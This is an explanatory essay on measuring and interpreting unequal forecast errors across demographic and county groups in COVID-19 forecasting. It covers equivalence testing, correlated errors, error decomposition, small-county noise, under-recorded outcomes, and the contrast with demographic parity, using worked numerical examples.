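In DemOpts, the model that Awasthi and colleagues trained to equalise errors, the ratio of errors in Asian counties to those in White counties was 0.55. The difference was not significant in Tukey's test, so the researchers counted the pair as having hard error parity. But the approximate interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 1.2, so the data are compatible both with equal errors and with errors in Asian counties about a quarter the size of those in White counties.

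Smolyak and colleagues treated a change from a significant to a non-significant difference as an increase in fairness. But a difference can also lose significance because the new errors are more variable, even if the ratio is unchanged. Their tests could also miss large changes. With only 21 Hispanic counties, they found no significant change in fairness even when the ratio rose from about 0.5 to at least 1.5. They did advise caution about their Asian groups, which had between two and five counties.

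Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, explain that an ordinary test assumes there is no disparity and looks for evidence against that assumption. If it finds none, the forecast may be fair or the sample may be too small to reveal a disparity. This gives a forecaster who wants to pass the test an incentive to supply as little data as possible.

Ten observations are enough to reach significance at the 1% level, but with five in each group this happens only if the real labels produce the most extreme of the 252 possible splits. A test that weak would miss most real disparities, so Gursoy and Kakadiaris are too optimistic when they cite the ten-observation figure as evidence that their method works well with small samples.

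### Testing for near-equality

Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption, so the auditor presumes that the disparity is too large and requires evidence that it is not. Schuirmann developed the usual method in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that two versions of a drug behave alike.

The auditor first chooses a margin, for example ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. One test then checks whether the data rule out a ratio of 0.8 or less, and another whether they rule out 1.25 or more. The forecast passes only if both are ruled out. Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains. The paper recommends publishing the interval next to the margin so that readers can see how a different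 margin would change the result.

Huang and Hooker use three verdicts. A price or forecast passes if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. When they tested whether 34 Illinois car insurers quoted equal prices for equal risk, every insurer failed. Drivers in mostly non-White zip codes paid $34 to $158 more per year than those in comparable White ones.

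The next table shows these verdicts for ratios from Awasthi and colleagues, again assuming that each group's standard deviation equals its mean. "Individual" is a rival correction method that they tested.

| Model | Counties | Ratio to White counties | Approximate 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 127 Black | 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.27 | Fail |
| Uncorrected | 126 Hispanic | 1.09 | 0.94 to 1.27 | Insufficient information |
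| Individual | 126 Hispanic | 1.00 | 0.86 to 1.16 | Pass |
| DemOpts | 6 Asian | 0.55 | 0.28 to 1.07 | Insufficient information |

The uncorrected model fails for Black counties because their errors are much smaller than those of White counties. An auditor who only wants to know whether forecasts are less accurate for minority counties could drop the lower limit and keep the upper one. The model would then pass for both Black and Asian counties, though the approximation is not very reliable with only six Asian counties.

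Equivalence testing needs a lot of data. Under the same assumption, a group with fewer than 56 counties could not pass even if its measured ratio were exactly one. With 127 counties, a forecast whose true ratio is one would pass only about 58% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 180 counties. The data do not include that many mostly Black or mostly Hispanic counties, so auditors would have to accept a wider margin or a greater risk of an inconclusive result.

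A ratio inside the margin doesn't show that the whole distributions are similar, as the Facebook model illustrates. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) extends the method to whole distributions by setting a margin on the distance between them. This distance has no obvious practical meaning, so it is hard to say how large is too large. The paper suggests setting the margin at the smallest distance that the test could reliably detect with the available data. This suits some scientific uses, but in a fairness audit it would give forecasters with less data a wider margin.

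### Neighbouring counties and successive weeks

The intervals above assume that each county provides independent evidence. But outbreaks cross county borders, and late reporting by a state health department affects many counties at once. If a forecast misses a wave in one Mississippi county, it has probably missed it in neighboring counties too.

Even a weak correlation makes a large difference. If every pair among n counties has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent counties. With 127 counties and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 17 independent counties. The factor F then rises from 1.2 to 1.6, even before allowing for correlation among White counties.

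A forecast that is too low this week is often too low next week, so successive weeks also provide overlapping information. If each week's error has a correlation of 0.8 with the next week's, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, 52 weeks of errors provide about as much information as six independent weeks. The 44,000 errors per model in the 2021 case study therefore contain far less information than 44,000 independent errors would. Shuffling labels week by week treats the weeks as independent and makes the p-values too small.

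Auditors can avoid part of the problem by averaging each county's errors over time before comparing groups, as Awasthi and colleagues did, or by shuffling the labels of whole counties. To account for neighbouring counties as well, they can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole states, with all their counties and weeks. Even with these methods, results from one period may not apply to another. Awasthi and colleagues tested their models on only 49 days in the autumn of 2020, and the disparities in the Forecast Hub audit changed greatly from one phase of the pandemic to the next.

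### Very large samples and very many groups

An ordinary test can detect smaller differences as the sample grows. Suppose a model has 44,000 independent errors, 76% of them from White counties as in the 2021 case study, with a standard deviation equal to their mean. A ratio of 1.03 is significant at the 1% level. Real forecasts are unlikely to have exactly equal errors in two groups, so almost all would fail with enough data. In an equivalence test, by contrast, more data narrow the interval and make it easier for a forecast with a small disparity to pass.

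Testing many groups also produces false positives. If an auditor tests 231 countries at the 5% level and the forecasts are equally good everywhere, about 12 countries will still seem to differ by chance. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns about this and recommends statistical corrections. The simplest is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0002 here.

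Comparing only the worst and best countries is also misleading, because chance alone can create a large gap between them. Suppose the true error is the same in all 231 countries, but chance typically moves each country's measured average error by 10%. The worst country's measured error will be about 28% above average and the best country's about 28% below, so the worst-to-best ratio will be about 1.8.

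Lum and colleagues worked out the size of the effect for the variance between groups:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the measure. Estimating the corrected measure's uncertainty is harder, because the standard method, bootstrapping, resamples the data and so adds chance variation of its own. Lum and colleagues derived a "double-corrected" estimate that removes both sources of variation. On a public dataset about income, the usual measures showed significant disparities between groups, while the corrected one did not.

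### Is there an accepted threshold?

Neither Awasthi and colleagues nor Smolyak and colleagues say how close to one the ratio must be. Gursoy and Kakadiaris leave measuring the extent of unfairness to future work. The limits of 0.8 and 1.25 are common in fairness software, but they come from the four-fifths rule in US employment law, not from research on forecasts.

Under that rule, an employer selecting one group at less than four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group counts as initial evidence of discrimination. Fairlearn stresses that this doesn't settle the case, because a court would still examine the circumstances and the cause of the disparity. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for turning this one part of discrimination law into a general measure of fairness and building it into popular toolkits.

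The rule fits forecast errors poorly for mathematical reasons as well. It compares rates of success, and the same limit can be far stricter for rates of failure. If an employer hires 90% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.91 and the employer passes. The rejection rates are 10% and 1%, so their ratio is 10. The result also depends on the error measure. The Virginia model's ratio is 1.20 with RMSE, which is within the upper limit of 1.25, but 1.44 with mean squared error, which is above it.

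The rule's legal standing is also weakening, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, is moving to withdraw the guidelines that contain it. FindLaw reports that the Justice Department called the guidelines' reading of the law unconstitutional in a June 2026 opinion. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action on part of the guidelines for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove much of the authority that 0.8 gets from the guidelines, though it would not show that 0.8 is a bad limit.

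A better way to choose a margin is to work out what the extra error would do. Suppose the reference group's error is 200 cases per 100,000 residents and one unexpected case in ten needs a hospital bed. A ratio of 1.25 means an extra error of 50 cases, or five beds, which could matter to a small hospital. If the reference group's error is 20 cases, the same ratio means half a bed. Auditors therefore need a limit on the gap between the two errors as well as on their ratio. Huang and Hooker require insurers to meet both kinds of limit, with a price gap of 5%, taken from a draft Colorado regulation, and a ratio of 0.8. They also insist on fixing the limits before looking at the data, since an auditor who already knows the ratio can always choose a margin that the ratio meets.

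## Why do forecasts err more for some groups than for others?

A forecast can be worse for one group because the group's outcomes are harder to predict, because the model suits the group poorly, or because the developers had too little data about it. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's expected squared error into three parts that match these causes, each with its own remedy. The split treats the data as accurate, so it misses a fourth possible cause, errors in the recorded outcomes.

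### Unavoidable error, bias and variance

Suppose the best possible forecast for a county, given the available data, is 50 cases per 100,000 residents next week. If outcomes vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, even this forecast has an expected squared error of 10² = 100. Statisticians usually call this unavoidable error noise.

A real model learns from one set of past data, and its forecast would have been a little different with another set. If developers could retrain it on many such sets, its forecasts for the county might average 44. The squared bias is then (50 − 44)² = 36. If the individual forecasts vary around 44 with a standard deviation of 8, the variance is 8² = 64. The three parts add up:

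expected squared error = unavoidable error + squared bias + variance = 100 + 36 + 64 = 200.

The table compares a group of such counties with a reference group.

| Part | Group | Reference group | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error | 100 | 64 | Better inputs |
| Squared bias | 36 | 16 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 64 | 20 | More data from the group |
| Expected squared error | 200 | 100 | |

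More data from the group reduces the variance because the model then depends less on which cases happened to be in the sample. A more flexible model reduces the bias if, for example, the old one could follow slow epidemics but not the sharp waves that are typical of the group. The unavoidable error can be reduced only by adding new information, such as a variable that explains why some weeks turn out worse than others.

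In the table, the ratio of squared errors is 2. Even a perfect model would only reduce it to 100 ÷ 64 = 1.56. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups' unavoidable errors differ, their expected errors can be equal only if the forecaster gets new information or accepts some bias or variance.

So a ratio of one doesn't show that the model did an equally good job for both groups. If the reference group's bias and variance added up to 136 instead of 36, both groups would have an error of 200, but only because the model did a much worse job for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

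The sum is exact for squared error, and Chen and colleagues prove similar versions for classifier error rates. Their theorem does not cover the pinball loss used in the COVID-19 audits. The same causes still increase that loss, but their contributions don't add up exactly.

### Finding out which part is to blame

Developers can estimate the variance by retraining a model on resampled data. The other two parts of the error, bias and noise, are harder to separate because both are defined relative to the best possible forecast, which nobody has. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) makes the same point about classifiers.

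One practical approach is to train the model on more and more data and extrapolate. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error usually follows a curve of the form

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ is what would remain with unlimited data, namely the unavoidable error plus any lasting bias.

They tested this on census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model wrongly put 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men in the lower bracket, a gap of 6 percentage points. The curves implied that unlimited data of the same kind would reduce this gap to about 4 points. The gap for the opposite mistake, putting low earners in the higher bracket, was 8 points, and the curves implied that more data would not reduce it.

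Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in other occupations. "Manager" may be too broad a category to separate well-paid women from badly paid ones, so recording more detailed job types could reduce these errors.

In another test, a model predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, a ratio of 1.6. Here the curves suggested that more reviews of books by women could remove the gap.

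A group that makes up a small share of the data doesn't always have a large error, though. When the researchers predicted deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%.

*A machine learning and clustering-based approach for county-level COVID-19 analysis* gives short case histories as one reason less populous areas are hard to forecast. Collecting more data from the group is difficult in county epidemics, because nobody can go back and record a longer history. A model can use data from similar counties, but this adds bias if the counties are less similar than they seem.

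### Why smaller counties are harder to forecast

Even a perfect forecast has larger errors per resident in a small county than in a large one. If each of n residents independently has a probability p of becoming a case this week, then

- standard deviation of the number of cases = √(np(1 − p)),
- standard deviation of cases per resident = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

In 1730, the mathematician Abraham de Moivre set out the rule that random variation grows only with the square root of the sample size. Wainer calls it *The Most Dangerous Equation* in his paper of that title because ignorance of it has done so much harm.

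If two counties have the same true rate of 1 case per 1,000 residents, a forecaster who knows this rate exactly will predict 10 cases in a county of 10,000 people and 1,000 in a county of 1,000,000. These forecasts will typically be off by about 3.2 and 32 cases. Per 1,000 residents, the error is 0.32 cases in the small county and 0.032 in the large one, so the small county's error is ten times as large and its squared error is a hundred times as large.

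Random error grows more slowly than population, so dividing errors by population, as the COVID-19 audits do, overcorrects for county size and makes forecasts look worse for small counties. Averaging over many small counties doesn't remove this effect, because a group error ratio averages the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel.

Real cases are not independent. *Unequal impact and spatial aggregation distort COVID-19 growth rates* found that a few very large outbreaks accounted for much of the total at every scale, from prisons and nursing homes to counties and countries. A prison outbreak that infects 200 people adds 20 cases per 1,000 residents in a county of 10,000, but 0.2 per 1,000 in a county of 1 million.

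If cases in the example cluster in separate outbreaks of ten, the small county averages one outbreak a week and has none in more than a third of weeks. Its typical error rises from 3.2 cases to 10. In general, outbreaks of m cases multiply the typical error by √m in both counties, so the ratio stays at ten.

The population effect is weaker when randomness affects everyone in a county at once, because having more residents doesn't average it out. A holiday, a new variant or a change in behaviour can push up the whole county's rate. *SIR Model with Stochastic Transmission* (2020) separates the two kinds of uncertainty in a simulated epidemic. Uncertainty from individual infections matters less as the population grows, but uncertainty from changes in transmission remains. The table shows the effect of also letting each county's rate vary randomly by about 20%.

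| Source of randomness | Error per 1,000, county of 10,000 | Error per 1,000, county of 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cases | 0.32 | 0.032 | 10 |
| Outbreaks of ten cases | 1.0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Independent cases and a 20% swing | 0.37 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Outbreaks of ten cases and a 20% swing | 1.02 | 0.22 | 4.6 |

The tenfold ratio therefore applies to an idealised case, and the true ratio could be much lower. This may explain why Abrar and colleagues found only slightly larger errors in the least urban counties than in big cities, and why that gap nearly disappeared in forecasts four weeks ahead. Over a month, the rate has more time to change unexpectedly, and if the swing in the third row grows from 20% to 50%, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.2.

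Clustering can cause bias as well as noise. Many simple epidemic models assume that every infected person infects about the same number of others, but in practice most infect few people and some infect many. *Beyond $R_0$* (2020) compared the two assumptions for six diseases and found that the simple model consistently predicted outbreaks that were too large, a bias that a better model can correct.

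### Evidence from real forecasts

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub against a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count. Most teams had less skill in smaller counties, which the paper attributes to the greater role of chance. But three teams showed the opposite pattern, and the Hub's ensemble did about equally well, relative to the baseline, in counties of every size. Some of the other teams' extra error in small counties was probably avoidable, because if chance were the whole explanation, the ensemble should have had less skill there too.

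Hospital forecasts show a similar pattern. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* found that less populous counties usually had larger and more variable errors, even after dividing the errors by hospital capacity.

In *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, White and León (2026) tried to measure, without using any forecasts, how predictable an epidemic is. Their score runs from 0% for pure noise to 100% for a perfectly regular wave. It depends only on the shape of the curve, so it is the same for hospital admissions and admissions per resident. For COVID-19 admissions in 2022–23, it ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the United States as a whole, and the ensemble's typical error fell from 25% to 21% over that range.

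The score is an imperfect guide to unavoidable error because inconsistent reporting lowers it just as random transmission does. Its link with population was also mostly too weak to detect when White and León used weekly instead of daily data. The link was weaker, too, for the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19 and flu. White and León suggest that forecasts for small areas may need an explicit warning, and that these shares could be better to forecast there than counts.

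### What this means for rural and minority areas

Rural counties tend to have few residents, so their forecasts would have larger errors per resident even if no model were biased against them. According to one study, they are also likely to have shorter case histories, which adds variance. The same study says that less populous areas tend to be the least prepared for a surge, so a bad forecast could harm them most.

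For racial and ethnic groups, the effect depends on where people live. For example, one group might live in 90 counties of 10,000 people and 10 of a million, and the reference group in 50 of each. If cases are independent, the true rate is the same everywhere and the forecast is perfect, the average errors are 0.29 and 0.17 per 1,000. The ratio is 1.65, even though no one has neglected either group. Conversely, a group that lives mostly in large urban counties has an advantage, so its ratio could be close to one even if the model fits it badly.

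An auditor can check for this by comparing counties of similar size, or by simulating the errors that a perfect forecast would have in each group's counties. The simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about outbreaks, as the table above shows. Using neighbourhoods instead of counties would make the problem worse, because smaller areas have noisier counts.

### What equal error requires

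Chi and colleagues approached the question from the other direction and asked when two groups' squared errors will be equal. Their simplest answer concerns a model that gives the same forecast c for everyone. Its expected squared error in a group is

variance of the group's outcomes + (mean of the group's outcomes − c)².

If two groups' outcomes have the same mean and variance, this expression has the same value for both, whatever c is. A forecast of 1,000 cases for every county would then satisfy error parity on average, even though it would be useless.

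The condition is sufficient for equal errors but not necessary. If two groups have means of 10 and 20 cases and the same variance, a constant forecast of 15 also gives them equal errors, because it is 5 away from both means.

For models in general, Chi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the two squared errors. If all outcomes and forecasts lie between −M and M, then

gap ≤ 8M² × (distance between the groups' outcomes) + 3M × (difference between forecasts for the same outcome).

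The distance in the first term is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event. If 30% of one group's weeks have more than 50 cases per 100,000 and only 10% of the other's do, the distance is at least 0.2. A developer can't change this term, because it depends on the epidemic and the records, not the model.

The second term depends on the model. If the average forecast for weeks in which counties recorded 50 cases per 100,000 was 48 in one group and 35 in the other, the difference for that outcome is 13. The formula averages these differences over all outcomes, once with each group's outcome frequencies as weights, and uses the smaller result. Poor inputs can make this term large because they tend to keep a model's forecasts close to the overall average, even in weeks that turn out to be severe.

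If both terms are zero, the errors must be equal. The formula is therefore useful for identifying causes, and Chi and colleagues used it to design training methods that shrink the second term. But it gives little information about the size of a gap. For example, if cases and forecasts per 100,000 always lie between 0 and 100, no squared error can exceed 10,000. Yet a distance of 0.2 makes the first term 8 × 100² × 0.2 = 16,000.

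The formula also does not show that groups with different outcomes must have different errors. Suppose one group's outcomes vary around 10 and the other's around 20, with the same variance. A model that is given the group and forecasts 10 for the first and 20 for the second minimises the overall error, and its errors are equal for both groups. Chi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a model built to minimise overall error will "inevitably" have unequal errors when outcomes differ between groups.

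The two papers also disagree about remedies. Chen and colleagues prefer to collect more data, because forcing a model towards equality can make it less accurate. Chi and colleagues reply that collection is sometimes too slow, too expensive or impossible. Both points apply in a pandemic, since health departments can expand testing for next month, but this week's forecast has to use existing data.

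### When the recorded outcome is wrong

If 100 people in a group catch a disease but the county records only 40 of them, a forecast of 42 has a measured error of 2 and a true error of 58. The next table compares that group with a reference group that has more testing.

| | Group with little testing | Reference group |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 100 | 100 |
| Cases recorded | 40 | 90 |
| Forecast | 42 | 80 |
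| Measured error | 2 | 10 |
| True error | 58 | 20 |

The ratio is 0.2 using the measured errors, so the neglected group seems to have a much better forecast, but it is 2.9 using the true errors.

None of the three parts of the error reveals that the records leave out infections. A model that matches the records perfectly has no bias, variance or unavoidable error, however many infections are missing. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws of this kind from their analysis.

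The harm depends on whether officials know how many infections testing misses. If they know that testing finds 40% of infections, they can divide the forecast by 0.4 and plan for 105, which is only 5 too many. The harm is greatest when they treat the count as complete or have no good estimate of what it misses.

Smolyak and colleagues cite a study of blood samples that found US infections were 3 to 10 times the reported number at various times in 2020. Under-recording by the same factor everywhere would have little effect on a group error ratio, but access to testing was unequal. Abrar and colleagues cite evidence that Latino communities had less access, and that rural areas tested less and so detected a smaller share of their cases.

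Steady under-testing makes measured errors smaller, yet Hispanic and rural counties had larger ones. A likely reason is that testing there was erratic as well as scarce. If 100 people are infected every week, and tests find 40 of them one week and 80 the next, a forecast of 40 for the second week is off by 40 even though the epidemic hasn't changed. Lopez and colleagues report that the definition of a case changed over time and differed between states, and that states often revised their counts. Their main results held when they left out the revised weeks, but this can't correct for infections that were never recorded.

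Deaths are harder to miss than infections, but death records still contain errors. According to CDC research that Abrar and colleagues describe, death certificates that gave the wrong race led to an undercount of COVID-19 deaths of 33% among American Indians and Alaska Natives, compared with 3% among Hispanic people and 3% among Asian and Pacific Islander people. If 100 American Indians died and the certificates identified 67 of them, a forecast of 67 deaths would appear to have no error, although it was 33 too low.

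Misrecorded race matters most for forecasts made separately for each group. It doesn't change a county's total, because the death is still counted there. Missing information can change the total if an agency discards incomplete records, which Abrar and colleagues say often happens. Official death counts also leave out deaths that the pandemic caused indirectly. Smolyak and colleagues cite a finding that these were three to four times as common among Black people, so using death counts to correct case counts can carry the disparity in death counts into the corrected case counts.

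### Is it unfair if nobody could have done better?

One view is that a gap in errors between groups is unfair only if someone could have acted differently. If a county of 10,000 people has larger errors per resident only because of chance, the forecaster has not neglected it. Without new information, the forecaster could equalise the errors only by giving someone else a worse forecast. Similarly, Tsai and colleagues write that when a community has larger absolute errors solely because it has more cases, this "should not be considered unfairness". Chen and colleagues also accept that in some fields a difference in accuracy may not count as discrimination. White and León ask whether forecasting competitions should adjust their scores for how predictable each season was, which would avoid blaming modellers for bad luck.

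The other answer is that the cause of a gap affects the choice of remedy but not whether the gap matters, because the error affects people who use the forecast either way. A hospital that runs out of beds is no better off if the error was unavoidable. Abrar and colleagues defend equal errors on similar grounds, because officials have used case numbers to allocate beds.

Its defenders can add that much "unavoidable" error results from earlier decisions, such as where to put testing sites, and is unavoidable only given the data those decisions produced. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* describes noise as a feature of how people collect data, not of how a model learns. Even the error caused by chance in transmission can be partly reduced. *Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic* (2012) says that the effect of chance on forecasts can't be reduced "without modifying the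 system", but public health agencies routinely modify the system. For example, better infection control in a rural prison would prevent outbreaks and also make the county's cases easier to predict.

The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about whether the forecaster is to blame and the second is about what the group is owed. Even when the forecaster is blameless, the government can still owe a small county more spare beds, or a forecast with a range that reflects its uncertainty. Tsai and colleagues come close to this position. They say that many models will have "small but inevitable levels of unfairness", and that developers should report these so that officials can allow for them.

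The first answer is also easy to abuse, because nobody can measure unavoidable error directly, so a forecaster can always blame a gap on it. The claim is credible only if the forecaster has tried better inputs, a more flexible model and more data, and the gap has barely changed.

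## How does equal error differ from demographic parity?

Demographic parity compares the forecasts different groups receive, regardless of outcomes, while equal error compares each group's forecasts with its outcomes. A perfect forecast always has equal errors, but it satisfies demographic parity only if the groups' outcomes are alike. For this reason, Castelnovo and colleagues call demographic parity "non-conservative", meaning it usually requires departing from the status quo.

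### Weak and strong demographic parity

The weak form of demographic parity requires the average forecast to be the same in every group. According to Gursoy and Kakadiaris, Calders and colleagues proposed this in 2013 alongside their criterion of equal average residuals. The strong form requires the whole distribution of forecasts to be the same. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, write the strong form as a condition on every possible value z:

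share of the group's forecasts at or above z = share of all forecasts at or above z.

Exact equality is rare, so the two shares may differ by up to a chosen limit. The largest difference over all values of z is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Between two groups, it is 0 if their forecasts have the same distribution and 1 if the ranges of their forecasts don't overlap.

Suppose the forecast for one group is 30 cases every week, and the forecast for a second group alternates between 10 and 50. Both average 30, so the weak form of demographic parity holds. But if officials send a mobile testing unit whenever the forecast reaches 40, the second group gets a unit every other week and the first never gets one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two groups' forecasts is 0.5, so the strong form fails. In *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint*,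 Tierny, Charpentier and Hu split such departures from the strong form into differences in the groups' averages and differences in their spread. In this example, the whole departure comes from the difference in spread.

The strong form prevents this problem at every threshold. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if a forecast satisfies the strong form, so does any yes-or-no decision based only on whether the forecast reaches a given threshold.

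Developers can't achieve demographic parity just by leaving race out of the model. Castelnovo and colleagues explain that other inputs carry information about the group. A model that uses last week's cases, for example, will forecast more cases for whichever group had more.

### Two groups with 40 and 20 cases

Suppose one group has 40 cases per 10,000 residents every week and another has 20. The table shows five possible forecasts, with the harder-hit group first.

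| Forecasts | Errors (forecast minus outcome) | Equal absolute errors? | Demographic parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0 and 0 | Yes | No |
| 45 and 25 | +5 and +5 | Yes | No |
| 30 and 30 | −10 and +10 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 and 25 | −15 and +5 | No | Yes |
| 20 and 40 | −20 and +20 | Yes | No |

The perfect forecast has a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 1, the largest possible violation of demographic parity. The forecast of 30 for both groups meets both criteria but is useless for deciding how to divide resources between them. If each group has 100,000 residents and one case in ten needs a hospital bed, the groups need 40 and 20 beds. Officials who have 60 beds and trust this forecast will give each group 30, leaving the harder-hit group ten beds short and the other with ten empty beds. With the forecast of 45 and 25, they would divide the beds about 39 to 21, close to what the groups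 need.

By percentage error (25% against 50%), the group without enough beds would even seem to have the better forecast.

Demographic parity fails here because the groups' needs differ, and a forecast can satisfy it only by leaving out that difference. Equal absolute error fails because it ignores the direction of the errors, so the forecast in the last row, which swaps the two groups' numbers, still has a group error ratio of exactly one.

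Neither criterion limits how large the errors can be. Setting a fixed maximum error for every group does, and Agarwal and colleagues also show how to train models to stay within it. With a maximum of 5 cases, the forecasts in the first two rows would pass and the other three would fail.

### How much error does demographic parity force?

When two groups have different outcomes, a forecaster can satisfy demographic parity only by making errors. Chi and colleagues proved a lower limit on those errors for any forecasting method. The limit depends on the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' outcome distributions. For two equally long lists of numbers, this distance is the average absolute difference between the numbers after both lists are sorted and paired in order. For example, if weekly cases are 20, 40 and 60 in one group and 10, 20 and 30 in the other, the differences are 10, 20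 and 30, and the distance is 20.

Let D be the distance between the two groups' outcomes and d the distance between their forecasts. If D is larger than d, then

sum of the two groups' mean squared errors ≥ ½(D − d)².

Under strong demographic parity, d is zero. In the example with 40 and 20 cases, D is 20, so the squared errors must add up to at least ½ × 20² = 200, however much data the forecaster has. A forecast of 30 for both groups reaches this minimum, with squared errors of 100 + 100 = 200.

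The proof uses a path from one group's outcomes to the other's that passes through each group's forecasts. The path's length is at least D. Going from a group's outcomes to its forecasts adds at most that group's RMSE, and going from one group's forecasts to the other's adds d, so the two RMSEs must add up to at least D − d. If two numbers add up to 20, the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 10, which gives the 200.

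The same formula covers partial parity. If the forecaster moves the forecasts only partway together, to 36 and 24, then d is 12 and the limit falls to ½ × 8² = 32. Each forecast is off by 4, so the squared errors add up to exactly 32.

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, gives a simpler limit for absolute errors. Under demographic parity, the two groups' average absolute errors must add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes, which is 20 here. This limit holds even under the weak form of parity. If both groups' forecasts average 30 while their outcomes average 40 and 20, each group's average absolute error must be at least 10.

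Demographic parity still allows forecasts to differ between counties. Tierny and colleagues derive the most accurate forecast that satisfies the strong form when the underlying model is linear. It keeps each case's position within its own group but replaces the group's average and standard deviation with their averages across groups. Suppose the groups are the same size, and their best forecasts average 40 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5 in each. A county in the harder-hit group with a best forecast of 45 is one standard deviation above its group's average, so its new forecast is 35. A county in the other group with a best forecast of 15 gets 25. Officials can still see which counties are worst off within each group, but not that one group is worse off than the other.

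The lower limit applies to the total of the two groups' errors, so one group can bear the whole loss. Suppose the harder-hit group makes up a tenth of the population, and a developer wants the forecast that satisfies demographic parity with the smallest average absolute error overall. That forecast is 20 for everyone, which is exactly right for nine tenths of the population and off by 20 for the rest, so the overall average error is only 2. Zhao warns that a small overall loss of accuracy can hide a large loss for a minority, and recommends giving each group equal weight in training. In this example, equal weights help only if the developer squares the errors, which makes 30 the best common forecast. With absolute errors, every common forecast from 20 to 40 has the same total error.

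### When can both criteria hold?

If two groups' outcomes have the same distribution, a perfect forecast satisfies both criteria and the lower limit is zero. Real forecasts may still fail both. Suppose both groups have 10 cases in half of all weeks and 50 in the other half. The forecaster has good testing data from one group and can use them to predict which kind of week is coming, so the forecasts for that group are always right. The other group has no useful data, so its forecast is 30 every week and is always off by 20. The average forecast is the same in both groups, but the errors and the distributions of forecasts differ.

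In this case, equal error and strong demographic parity both reveal the problem, but they encourage different responses. The forecaster could achieve strong parity without any new data by guessing 10 or 50 at random for the second group. The second group's forecasts would then have the same distribution as the first group's, but their mean squared error would double from 400 to 800. The forecaster would need better data about the second group to equalise the errors without harming the first.

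When outcomes differ between the groups, a forecast that satisfies both criteria exactly must make errors in both groups, as the forecast of 30 does. Satisfying the criteria approximately can add much less error. Zhao trained a neural network on data about law students, with a penalty that discouraged it from representing the two groups differently. The strongest penalty reduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups' predictions from 0.296 to 0.048, and the gap between their errors from 0.011 to 0.006. The overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035.

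Reducing the gap between groups' errors doesn't always reduce the gap between their forecasts, or vice versa. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *FairMT*, penalise only the gap in errors and argue that this also brings the groups' predictions closer together. But in the example with 40 and 20 cases, replacing a forecast of 25 for both groups with the perfect forecast reduces the gap in absolute errors from 10 to 0 and widens the gap between the forecasts from 0 to 20.

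### Forecasts that allocate a benefit

The best argument for demographic parity is that it doesn't rely on recorded outcomes, which may be unfair. Castelnovo and colleagues consider it reasonable when nobody can trust those outcomes, when past injustice has shaped the data, or when people want to make groups more equal regardless of the data. Equal error is little help in these cases because it depends on comparing forecasts with those same records.

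*FairST* (Yan and Howe, 2019) forecasts hourly demand for shared bikes in Seattle and for a ride-hailing service in Austin. Companies use such forecasts to decide where to send bikes and drivers. A neighbourhood with few bikes records few trips, which can lead companies to send even fewer bikes there.

To counter this, Yan and Howe penalised their model for differences in forecast demand per resident. One version compared areas where the White share of residents exceeded the city average with all other areas. This is a weak form of demographic parity, adjusted for population.

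| City | Forecast | Average absolute error | Gap in demand per resident (paper's scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Recorded demand | 0 | 112.6 |
| | Model without penalty | 0.382 | 83.1 |
| | Model with strong penalty | 0.404 | 10.6 |
| Austin | Recorded demand | 0 | 80.1 |
| | Model without penalty | 0.472 | 76.3 |
| | Model with strong penalty | 0.524 | 0.3 |

The strong penalty raised the error by 6% in Seattle and 11% in Austin. By demographic parity, a perfect forecast of recorded demand would have been less fair than either version of the model. That makes sense if areas with fewer recorded trips have too few bikes. If residents of some areas prefer the bus, the penalty sends them bikes they don't want. Trip records alone can't distinguish these cases, so the argument for parity depends on outside evidence about what people need.

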